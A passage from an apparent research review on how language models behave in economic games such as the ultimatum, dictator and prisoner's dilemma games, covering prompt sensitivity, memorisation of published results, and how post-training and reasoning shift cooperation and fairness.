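They also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept. The averages ranged from 0.2 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 46.7 per cent for Mistral, which corresponds to an α of about 7. Llama 3.3 70B would accept 10 per cent, which corresponds to an α of only about 0.12, but as a proposer it offered 44 per cent on average. A researcher would therefore describe Llama as fair-minded or as nearly indifferent to unfairness, depending on which role they looked at.

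Results are mixed on how the size of the pot affects models' offers. In the Indian experiment, people offered a smaller share as the pot grew, but only one of the ten models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so consistently. Araujo and Uhlig found that making the pot ten times larger lowered four models' offers by 5 to 13 percentage points, raised Gemma 3's by about 6, and did not change GPT-5 mini's. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, the size of the pot had almost no effect.

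*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by multiplying every payoff by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves the better choice in each situation unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku cooperated more at the two higher levels than at the lowest, while Mistral Large barely changed. Switching the prompt between English, French, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese changed cooperation about as much as changing the stakes did. These are older models, and the prompts also gave each player a cooperative or selfish personality, so the results may not hold for a current model without an assigned personality. The four studies give no general rule for predicting how a model will handle a $10,000 contract from how it plays for an imaginary $10.

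### Playing for itself or advising a person

A deployed agent usually acts for somebody else. Araujo and Uhlig varied whether the model played for itself or for a person. In one version, the prompt told the model that it had $10 to divide. In another, a person with $10 asked the model how much to offer. The table shows their estimates for a $10 pot when the responder is another AI model, alongside the averages over all conditions.

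| Model | Average offer, all conditions | Playing for itself | Advising a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 92% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 34% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 27% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 9% | −1% |

The last two columns come from a regression that adds up separate effects, which is why one figure is slightly below zero. Llama 3.3 70B drops from 92 to 20 per cent, and from first place to fifth. That 72-point drop is larger than the 60-point gap between the most and least generous models' averages.

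Without Llama 3.3, the models rank in the same order in both columns, except that DeepSeek and Gemma change places. Including Llama 3.3 lowers the rank correlation to about 0.4. So for five of these six models, the offer a model makes for itself would be a fair guide to how its advice compares with the others', but nothing in how Llama 3.3 plays for itself shows that it is the exception.

Cook and colleagues found similar changes in the dictator game and also found an effect of grammar. They addressed the model as "you" in one version, asked it to take the role of "Player A" in another, and asked it to advise Player A in a third.

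| Model | Advising Player A | Playing, addressed as "you" | Playing as Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, Llama 4 Scout has a β above 0.5 when it plays and below 0.5 when it advises. The difference between the second and third columns for Mistral Small 3.1 is harder to understand, because the model itself divides the money in both cases.

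A model may be sensible to offer less as an adviser than as a player, since the money belongs to a client. These models could therefore have a stable disposition even though their offers change with the role. But a score from a game the model plays for itself may be the wrong one for predicting how it will handle a client's money. A model may also be too generous with that money. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 advised Player A to give away half even though the recipient could do nothing in return.

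### The same payoffs in a different story

Cook and colleagues also hid the dictator game inside other stories, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to a bank at a discount. The trader gets the discounted price if the bank accepts, or sells at the market price for the full $100,000 if it refuses. The discount corresponds to the dictator's gift, and a trader who wants as much money as possible should offer no discount.

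Offers fell towards zero as the stories became more anonymous and less obviously about sharing. In the currency versions, both Llama 4 models offered nothing. Cook and colleagues think this is partly because the models no longer connected the problem with published research on dictator games. But the story also changes what counts as decent behaviour, since few people would call a trader unfair for selling at the market price. Cook and colleagues arrived at these stories through considerable trial and error, so the results show how much a story can change the answers, and ordinary rewordings may have much less effect.

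Descriptions of the player had less influence than the story. Cook and colleagues gave seven models 60 invented personas with different ages, occupations and home towns, and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The personas and their position in the prompt together accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's answers, but less than 6 per cent in every other model's. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, still offered 45 per cent and justified the offer in accounting terms.

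They also changed the models' behaviour without changing the prompt. They used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To find the direction, they wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one described the model as "rationally optimizing" and the other as "fair and equitable", then took the difference between the activations for each. Adding this difference pushed offers in the ordinary dictator game towards zero, and subtracting it pushed them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when they subtracted enough of it.

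The direction also worked in the ordinary game, even though the prompts used to find it all came from the currency story. This suggests that something inside the models connects the two versions, despite the large difference in their answers. It does not establish that the same thing governs behaviour in real work. Steering was less effective when Cook and colleagues tried it on a job-search problem, where the model had to weigh one wage offer against the chance of better ones later. The models' choices were also less consistent there.

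Every deployed model works under a system prompt. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested how it affects eight models in the dictator game (*Benevolent Dictators?*). They compared an empty system prompt and three very short ones with four longer ones from a public collection of the prompts used in DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. For each system prompt, they wrote ten neutral versions of the question and asked each version ten times.

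Most models split the money equally under most system prompts. Short prompts made little difference, but the DeepSeek and Grok system prompts made several models clearly more generous, including models from other developers. Claude's system prompt had little effect. A researcher who tests a model with "You are a helpful assistant" could therefore get a different score from one who tests it with its deployed system prompt.

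DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split throughout, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers changed a lot with the amount, the unit and small differences in phrasing. It gave away far more when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. Einwiller and colleagues also report that it often gave away most of the money, yet in Affonso's cooperation games it was among the least cooperative models. Both results may be right, because the studies used different games, but a researcher would draw opposite conclusions about the model's character from each.

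The format of the answer can also change what models decide. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Yao and colleagues tested four models on five decisions from the dictator game, the ultimatum game, the public goods game and a game about risk. When they replaced an open question with a list of 21 options, results changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision (55 per cent). Giving the models a persona changed 35.7 per cent of the results, and occupations had more effect than age, sex, education or ethnicity.

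These percentages count how many results changed, regardless of the size of the change. GPT-4o chose exactly $50 in all 100 runs of the ordinary dictator game, and when answers vary so little, a difference of a dollar or two can be statistically significant. This may be why personas seem to matter more here than in the work of Cook and colleagues, who measured how much of the variation personas explained.

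Wang and colleagues also reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found that the experiments differed in temperature, personas, payment rules and answer format. Only four reported how many invalid answers they had discarded. When two studies report different levels of generosity for the same model, the cause may be a design choice like these that neither examined.

### What unstable scores do to a prediction

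Psychologists use the term reliability for the share of the differences in scores that reflects lasting differences between those tested. The rest comes from accidents, such as the wording a researcher happened to choose. Suppose that the accidents affecting a game score have nothing to do with those affecting the measure of deployed behaviour. Then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game score × reliability of the deployment measure)

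The observed correlation is lower because chance variation affects each set of scores separately. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the game score has a reliability of 0.5 and the deployment measure has a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.44. The game score would then account for about 19 per cent of the variance in measured deployment behaviour, although the underlying disposition accounts for 64 per cent of the true variance. A researcher testing a few dozen models could easily miss a correlation of that size.

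Averaging over several wordings makes a game score more reliable. Repeating one wording thousands of times removes the randomness of single answers, but every answer still depends on that wording. At a reliability of 0.5, lasting differences account for half the variation in scores and accidents for the other half. If the accidents all come from the wording, averaging over ten unrelated wordings cuts their contribution to a tenth. The reliability then rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91, and the observed correlation with the deployment measure rises from 0.44 to 0.59. Einwiller and colleagues take a step in this direction by using ten versions of each question. Even a perfectly reliable game score would give a correlation of only 0.62, because the deployment measure would still limit it.

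Results from different wordings should not be averaged when the difference in wording corresponds to a real difference in deployment. Many of the changes in this section are large but predictable. For four of their six models, Araujo and Uhlig explained 84 to 94 per cent of the variation in offers using the size of the pot and whether each player was a person or an AI. Averaging Llama 3.3's 92 per cent as a player and 20 per cent as an adviser gives 56 per cent, which describes neither role. A company that wants a model to advise customers should test it as an adviser, with the system prompt it plans to use, and average only over details that will vary in the same way in real use.

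## Do models weigh the payoffs or repeat the published results?

A model that offers $45 in the ultimatum game may be weighing the payoffs, or it may be repeating published results from its training text. The most direct test so far changes the payoffs so that the published behaviour loses money. Of the twelve small models tested, one clearly followed the new payoffs, one seemed to follow the published result, and most of the others did neither.

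### Recognition, recall and choice

For a published result to decide a model's answer, the model has to recognise the situation as, for example, an ultimatum game. It also has to recall that people usually offer 40 to 50 per cent and reject offers below about a third. Finally, it has to base its choice on that result. A student who has read about the ultimatum game can recognise it and recall the results, but still decide for other reasons.

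Recognition and recall are fairly easy to test. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked models of the time to reproduce the instructions for two games. In the beauty contest, players choose a number and try to come closest to a fraction of the group's average. In the less famous 11–20 game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more for asking for exactly one less than the other player. The models reproduced the beauty contest instructions correctly in 75 to 100 per cent of attempts, but the best model did so in only 2.9 per cent of attempts for the 11–20 game.

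Earlier studies found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. But in the 11–20 game, most of the models that Gao and colleagues tested chose 19 or 20, while people typically choose 17, which takes more steps of reasoning. This fits the idea that remembering published results helped models in the beauty contest, which is famous, although the two games also differ in other ways.

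Gao and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 access to the paper that introduced the 11–20 game. The models' choices moved closer to the human ones but remained significantly different, so the models were not simply repeating the published results.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) reports an early sign of the same problem in the ultimatum game. GPT-4 sometimes mentioned the game by name in its reasoning. It played the usual two-turn game as theory recommends, but when the researchers added a third turn, which in effect swaps the roles of proposer and responder, it did not fully carry that strategy over. GPT-4 may have remembered a solution without understanding it, or the longer game may have been harder.

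### Changing the payoffs

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Raad Bin Tareaf describes SILICA, a set of games designed to separate memory from calculation. He tested twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each game comes in four versions. The first is the canonical game. The second has a new story and labels but the same payoffs, and the third also shifts the numbers.

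These versions alone can't settle the matter. A model that gives the same answer in a new story may be weighing the payoffs, or it may have recognised the old game underneath. The fourth version therefore changes the payoffs so that the published result is no longer profitable:

| Game | Changed rule |
|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperating always pays more than defecting |
| Ultimatum game | The responder gets 40 of the 100 points by rejecting |
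| 11–20 game | The bonus is for asking for more than the other player |
| Naming game | Players earn points for choosing different names, not the same one |

Bin Tareaf classifies a model by the share of its decisions that fit the new payoffs. At 70 per cent or more, the model follows the payoffs. At 30 per cent or less, it follows the script, meaning the published behaviour. Anything in between is mixed.

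In the ultimatum game, rejecting an offer earns more points than accepting it only when the offer is below 40. A player maximising points therefore rejects offers below 40, while a player following the published pattern rejects offers below about 30. The two rules lead to different decisions only for offers between 30 and 40. In the original design, the same model played both roles, and seven of nine models never made an offer in that range, so their responses could not show which rule they were following.

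Bin Tareaf solved this by having every model respond to the same nine offers, 20 times each. Six were below 40 points (10, 20, 25, 30, 33 and 37), and the other three were 40, 45 and 50. He did this under both the old and the new payoffs, which shows where each model starts accepting offers and whether that threshold moves when the payoffs change.

The threshold is much more informative than the 70 per cent rule. A model that rejected every offer up to 30 and accepted every higher one would be wrong only on 33 and 37. It would get seven of the nine offers right, or 78 per cent, so the rule would classify it as following the payoffs even if it had memorised the threshold. A model that rejected every offer would be right on the six below 40, or 67 per cent, just short of the cut-off. Bin Tareaf therefore bases his conclusions about this game on the thresholds.

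| What happened when rejection paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Rejected offers up to 37 and accepted from 40 | R1-Distill |
| Threshold rose | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Threshold fell | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral (50 to 45) |
| Threshold appeared at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| No threshold | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama-3.1 |
| No change | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5, Gemma-2 |

R1-Distill is the only one of the twelve models specially trained in reasoning, and 98 per cent of its decisions fit the new payoffs, compared with a median of 61 per cent. Bin Tareaf counts Qwen2.5-7B as moving only partway, although a consistent threshold at 40 would lose it no points. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, so it took 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 rejected almost every offer, even in the canonical game, where rejecting always loses money. These last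 three models didn't play like the people in published experiments or like someone trying to earn points.

Qwen3-32B is the strongest candidate for repeating published results from memory. It had no threshold in the canonical game. Under the new payoffs, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have earned it 7 and 3 points more. Bin Tareaf calls this a memorised boundary because it falls close to the human threshold of about a third.

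But concern for the other player could produce the same result. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, accepting 33 costs the responder 7 points and gives the proposer 67. A responder with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences who does not mind being behind (α = 0) and slightly dislikes being ahead (β = 0.2) accepts every offer in the canonical game. When rejection pays 40, it is worth 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32 to this responder, who therefore rejects 30 and accepts 33, as Qwen3-32B did. Lowering the payment for rejection to 20 would help distinguish the two explanations, because this responder's threshold would fall to 16, while a memorised threshold would stay near a third of the total.

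The prisoner's dilemma provides better evidence that models repeat published results. In the published experiments, people defect more in the last round. With SILICA's new payoffs, cooperating earns more in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of last rounds. Self-interest can't explain this, and kindness probably doesn't either. Three of the ten models with usable data defected in the last round even though they had no incentive to.

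Qwen3-32B also came closest to the human choices in the 11–20 game. It is the largest of the twelve models, and a larger model may both remember more text and reason better, so memory, reasoning or both could explain the result. Memory could therefore matter more in the far larger models that companies deploy, none of which were in this test. R1-Distill's result suggests that memory could matter less, since many deployed models are also trained to reason, but it comes from a single small model that completed only part of the test.

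The models rarely just repeated published averages. Only one of the twelve made ultimatum offers close to the human average of 40 per cent, and none cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at a rate within the human range of 20 to 50 per cent. In the public goods game, eight of eleven models began by contributing about half of their endowment, as people do. People then contribute less over time, but seven of the eleven models ended up contributing more. The models may have reproduced the start of the published experiments but not the later decline, or half may just be an obvious first choice.

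Bin Tareaf also asked the models, in separate conversations, whether they could name each game. Their answers did not predict any of the behaviour he measured. Twelve models are too few to rule out a link, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's recognition of a game as proof that it chose its move from memory.

Researchers can also rule out memory by using payoffs that nobody has published. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), they trained models on randomly generated payoff tables. The trained models gave nearly the same strategies when the options were reordered or a constant was added to every payoff, as they should if they were calculating from the payoffs. Language models can therefore learn to work out an equilibrium. The experiment doesn't show that models without this training do so, or how any model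 decides what is fair.

### Do models invent conventions or remember them?

The most detailed argument about memory concerns a different game, the naming game. Randomly paired players each choose a word, and they gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in 2025 that groups of language models playing this game can develop shared conventions without central direction. After many pairings, the whole group settled on one word.

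*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the models may have been reproducing published research because of data leakage, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Leakage and emergent behavior would produce the same observations, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. The paper also points out that the program made players keep only the last matching word, which makes further matches on that word more likely under either explanation.

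To test for leakage, researchers showed 14 models the game's rules, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful word. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge. But the first question hints that there may be a theory to recognise. The answers show what models can identify when asked, which may not be what influences them when they choose a word.

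Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They had chosen the naming game partly because knowing that groups converge does not tell a player which word will win. When they asked the models who they were playing against, every answer assumed a single opponent, although most published work on the game involves a population. A model that stuck with its first successful word would also make group agreement harder, because different pairs would settle on different words.

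The paper also reports that a small group of players who always used a new word could overturn an established convention. Models that simply repeated what had worked should have resisted the change. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B sometimes abandoned a convention even without such a group.

This is a good answer to the claim that the models were following a memorised rule. It is a weaker answer to the wider objection that models repeat published results, because researchers have also published experiments in which committed minorities overturn conventions. In those experiments, which used human groups, the minority had to reach 21 to 25 per cent of the group. In SILICA, Bin Tareaf could estimate this threshold for seven models. Two needed 20 per cent and five needed at least 30, so the models were not reproducing the published number.

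In SILICA's own naming game, some of what looked like memory came from showing every player the names in the same order. Six models agreed on a name as early as the program could detect a convention. In the five cases with detailed records, the first twenty pairs all matched, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the models were retrieving a convention instead of negotiating one. When he gave each player the names in a different order, the five models still agreed on a shared name, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50.

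The defence of the naming game does not extend to games about dividing money, which have well-known human results that a model could copy. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede this in a footnote. In informal experiments with the ultimatum game in early 2024, most models responded, when asked, that they had based their choices on the existing literature.

### Can a model's stated reasons settle it?

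Araujo and Uhlig reached the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They judged from the models' stated reasons that "Parrot Mode", in which models copy responses from published experiments, played little or no role.

The models often explained generous offers by the risk of rejection, but published papers give the same explanation, so a model that had absorbed the results could have absorbed the explanation too. Araujo and Uhlig's format put the reason before the amount, which allows the reason to influence the offer. But a familiar amount could also shape the reason, so the order is weak evidence that the models weighed the payoffs.

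A model's stated reasons can also conflict with its choices. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 said it chose 19 in the 11–20 game to avoid losses. That reason should have led it to choose lower numbers in a version where asking for less always cost the same small amount, but its answers did not change. So a model's statement that it relied on published results is weak evidence that it did.

The offers are more informative. The six models' average offers varied too widely for all of them to be repeating the human average. But textbooks also describe the self-interested solution, which is to offer almost nothing, and GPT-5 mini, which offered 8 per cent on average, could be repeating that. Only the offers well above half match neither published answer. Araujo and Uhlig also found that DeepSeek-R1 offered 27 percentage points more to a person than to another AI model, and three other models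 offered 7 to 13 points more. They suggest that this may reflect what the models learned from experiments on people. Gemma 3, however, offered people 24 points less.

### What recall would mean for deployment

If a remembered result decides some of a model's answers, its average score mixes two things. Suppose that memory decides a share r of the answers and produces m dollars in those cases, while the model would otherwise give d dollars. Then

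average score = r × m + (1 − r) × d

Two hypothetical models both remember an even split of $100, so m is 50. Model A relies on memory for 80 per cent of its answers and would otherwise give $10, so its score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42. Model B relies on memory for 20 per cent of its answers and would otherwise give $35, so its score is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 35 = 38. Model A looks more generous in the game, but in a task that neither model recognises, A gives $10 and B gives $35, so the game scores do not match either the amounts given or the ranking. Offers fell when Cook and colleagues turned the dictator game into a currency trade, which would fit this account, although the new story also changed what counts as fair.

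This pessimistic case assumes that what the model remembers applies only to the game. But the training text also contains a great deal about fairness in wages, inheritances and business deals. A model may have learned a general rule, such as dividing a gain equally when neither side has a better claim, from this text as well as from the experiments. It could then apply that rule in deployment, even without recognising the situation as a game. The rule would still be a disposition even though it came from training text, just as a person's sense of fairness is still a disposition if it came partly from books.

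Models may also recognize games in deployment. A user who asks how to divide $10 with a stranger who can refuse has described an ultimatum game. The published results could then influence the model's advice, and the canonical game would be a good test of that advice. A user who asks for help negotiating delivery dates, warranties and a price over several weeks has described something much less familiar, so the canonical game may be a worse test.

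For that buyer, SILICA's changed ultimatum game is probably more relevant than the canonical one. The 40 points for rejecting an offer are like a firm quote from another supplier, and a competent agent should refuse anything worse. A model that accepts 10 points when it could have 40 may make the same mistake with a client's money, whether it is relying on memory or failing to take in the alternative. None of these studies tested whether the mistake carries over, but a company could check for it before deployment by changing the value of the alternative and seeing whether the model's decisions change too.

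## How does training shape what a model does in a game?

Published experiments in the training text influence a model's choices in games, but so does later training, sometimes a great deal. In one comparison, models cooperated in about half of their decisions before post-training and about a tenth afterwards. Later training makes a game a worse predictor of behavior in deployment only if it changes answers to game-like prompts without a matching change in ordinary work. Researchers have measured its effect on choices in games much more thoroughly than its effect on work.

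### What each stage could teach

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any document. The collection includes writing by generous people, hard bargainers and swindlers, so how much a base model shares in a game probably depends on whose writing the prompt resembles.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example conversations in which an assistant does what a user asks. These examples can affect how the model plays a game even if they never mention money. A model that learns to be accommodating might share more, while one that learns to take stated goals seriously might keep more when the prompt asks for as many points as possible.

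In preference learning, people or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A judge comparing answers to the dictator game sees little besides the split, and giving $50 looks kinder than giving nothing. When the model handles a long purchase for a client, the same judge may prefer the answer that saves the client money. Preference learning could therefore reward generosity in the game but discourage it in purchasing tasks.

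Some developers, including Anthropic, also write down principles for the model and use them to produce or grade training answers. Training on a principle about treating third parties fairly could teach the model to be fair to suppliers as well as to strangers in a game, or it could teach the model to be fair only when a question is obviously about ethics. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of this training.

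Finally, developers use reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks. The model works through a mathematics problem or a long computer task, and training reinforces whatever led to a correct result. This training does not reward sharing. A payoff table looks a lot like a mathematics problem, and the textbook solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

### Before and after post-training

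*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of training stages. It tested seven families of small models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. Each family had a base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds. The models were told there was a 99 per cent chance of another round and asked to aim for a high long-run payoff. The table shows how often they cooperated when they could see the last forty rounds, averaged over four payoff levels.

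| Game | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Restraint in using a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Paying to benefit two other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteering when one volunteer is enough | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joining a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Most of the fall had already happened by the end of instruction tuning. This would make sense if the models had mainly learned to pay attention to the rules and the stated objective, though it is a little surprising if we think instruction tuning teaches models to be nice.

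The base models' higher rates may not reflect generosity either. In the game of paying to benefit others, they cooperated 53 to 54 per cent of the time whether the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random between two options. They did respond to payoffs when deciding whether to volunteer, doing so 81 per cent of the time when the cost was low and 70 per cent when it was high. But in all five games in the table, the post-trained versions responded more strongly to the payoffs on average. Post-training may have replaced some aimless cooperation with a response to incentives.

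Further training did not make the models more selfish in every game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount of money, and the lower claimant receives a bonus at the other's expense. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, although both do better if they both claim a lot. The average claim rose from 40 per cent of the way up the allowed range in the base models to 67 per cent after instruction tuning and 62 per cent after the later stage of training.

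When Liu and colleagues put forty past rounds in the prompt instead of two, cooperation fell by about 8 percentage points in the instruction-tuned models and 11 in the models from the later training stage, but by only about 1 in the base models. A deployed agent may carry a long record of earlier dealings, so a short game could overstate how much it will cooperate.

There is other evidence that post-training affects short games differently from long ones. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well the probabilities of 120 base models and their post-trained counterparts predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, post-trained models predicted better about four times as often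 as base models, and their predictions were closer to the equilibrium.

Predicting people differs from playing, because a model can expect a person to reject an insulting offer that the model itself would accept. Still, the same training helped in one-shot games and hurt in longer ones, so its effect in a one-shot game is a poor guide to its effect in a negotiation.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models' answers with human answers from many psychology experiments. Post-trained versions of Qwen, Olmo and Llama models matched the human answers less well than the base versions did. The match was worse still when the prompt used the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. Part of what post-training teaches may therefore depend on the text looking like a chat. This dependence does little to weaken predictions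 about deployment, since deployed assistants normally use the template too. A habit that depends on a tidy payoff table would be more of a problem, because few real tasks contain one.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Two 2025 studies suggested that training shapes what a model does in a game. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first had GPT-4o play a one-shot public goods game. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 of 100 when it worked through fifteen reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also cut cooperation by more than half.

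The model's training was the same in every condition, so these differences come from what it did before answering. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and they were not entirely neutral. In one trial, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", and a model that follows such a plan will contribute less.

They then compared four pairs of models, again with 100 trials per game. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with reasoning.

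| Pair | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Giving in the dictator game fell in every pair, but results in the other two games were less consistent. Li and Shirado switched reasoning on within a single named model only for Claude, which hardly changed. In the other three pairs, the reasoning model had also been trained differently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning before an answer from the effect of the training that taught the model to reason. Without any reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's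 dilemma, although it gave away nearly half the money in the dictator game. Its dictator score was therefore a poor guide to its cooperation in another game, and there is even less reason to trust it as a guide to deployment.

A model's partners also affected its behaviour. In ten-round public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, GPT-4o cooperated less over time and o1 cooperated more. Groups with two of each ended up cooperating less than half the time. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also describes reasoning models as free-riders in public goods games.

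*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on textbook economics problems carried over to interactive games. It conjectures that rewarding correct final answers biases a model towards mutual best responses, which in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma means that both players defect.

Later results make the contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models look less important. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. The more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, nearly always defected when a game was played only once. Gemini 3 Flash did so both with and without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, and it contributed in only about 20 per cent of public goods games.

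In a footnote, Tewolde and colleagues speculate, without testing the idea, that developers now train all their models on reasoning traces, the written-out reasoning of earlier models. If so, a model could have learned the conclusions that reasoning tends to reach, and switching its reasoning off would not bring back the cooperation.

A simpler explanation for defection in *CoopEval* is also possible: every prompt told the model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected was following instructions. This may help explain why GPT-4o contributed about 20 per cent of the time in *CoopEval* but 96 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's direct-answer test, even though a contributed point returned half a point to the contributor in both games. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o reasoned before answering in *CoopEval*, which had lowered its cooperation in Li and Shirado's study.

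This is not a flaw for every purpose, since a purchasing agent gets similar instructions.

Tewolde and colleagues found that models given the same selfish instruction cooperated much more when the rules rewarded cooperation. The models achieved 7 per cent of the possible gain from full cooperation when they played once under the ordinary rules, 59 per cent when they played repeatedly with the same partner, 70 per cent when they could hand their decisions to a mediator, and 80 per cent when they could agree on binding payments. Suppliers and customers often have contracts and expect to deal with each other again, so the one-shot rate would greatly underestimate how much a model cooperates under those conditions.

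### Training a preference on purpose

Fine-tuning experiments give researchers more control, because they choose the preference and then check whether the model has acquired it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with attitudes to risk instead of sharing. Their models chose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. They describe the value of a portfolio as

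V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation of the return, and β measures the dislike of risk. Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 20, and portfolio B has 10 and 30. With a β of 0.003, A is worth 4.7 and B is worth 7, so the model should choose B. With a β of 0.011, A is worth 1.2 and B is worth −1, so it should choose A. These two values of β are roughly the lowest and highest that they estimated for twelve models, all of which were averse to risk.

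To give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen β, they calculated the difference in value between the two portfolios in each training example. They converted this difference into the odds that the model should choose A over B, and adjusted the model's weights until its actual odds were close to the target. Then they tested it on pairs of portfolios it had not seen in training. With a target β of 0.0045 the estimate was 0.00456, and with a target of 0.0001 it was 0.000087. They claim that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, which is wrong given their own standard errors, but the misses are too small to matter much in practice.

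This is strong evidence that training can set a preference precisely within one kind of task, but much weaker evidence of a general attitude to risk. Before fine-tuning, rewording the question changed the estimate for another model, Ministral 3, from 0.011 to 0.004, enough to reverse its predicted choice between A and B. Asking four models to reason before answering raised the estimate for two and lowered it for the other two. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether these preferences persist through longer deliberation or in other economic decisions.

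Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained models directly on social dilemmas, using rewards based on moral theories. These included utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total consequences, and deontology, which judges them by rules or duties. According to *MoralReason* (2025), their trained model applied what it had learned to similar games. But *MoralReason* argues that the training and test games were too alike to show that the model had learned anything general. A model that cooperates in both may have learned a moral principle, or only a habit of cooperating in games presented as payoff tables.

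In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) started from the opposite complaint, that ordinary models cooperate too much and respond too little to incentives. They calculated the best choices for a self-interested player and for a moral one, then fine-tuned models on those choices. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu say that this fine-tuning also improved safety behaviour outside the training domain.

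That kind of transfer matters here, but the claim comes from members of the same team. Safety behaviour is also quite different from bargaining or dividing a budget. A more relevant test would be to train a model to share in games and then measure how much it concedes when negotiating a long purchase for a client.

### A general disposition or a habit tied to a format

A habit that comes from post-training can be a real disposition, like a rule learned from the training text. Training confounds a game result only when it affects the model's behavior on game-like prompts differently from its behavior on other prompts.

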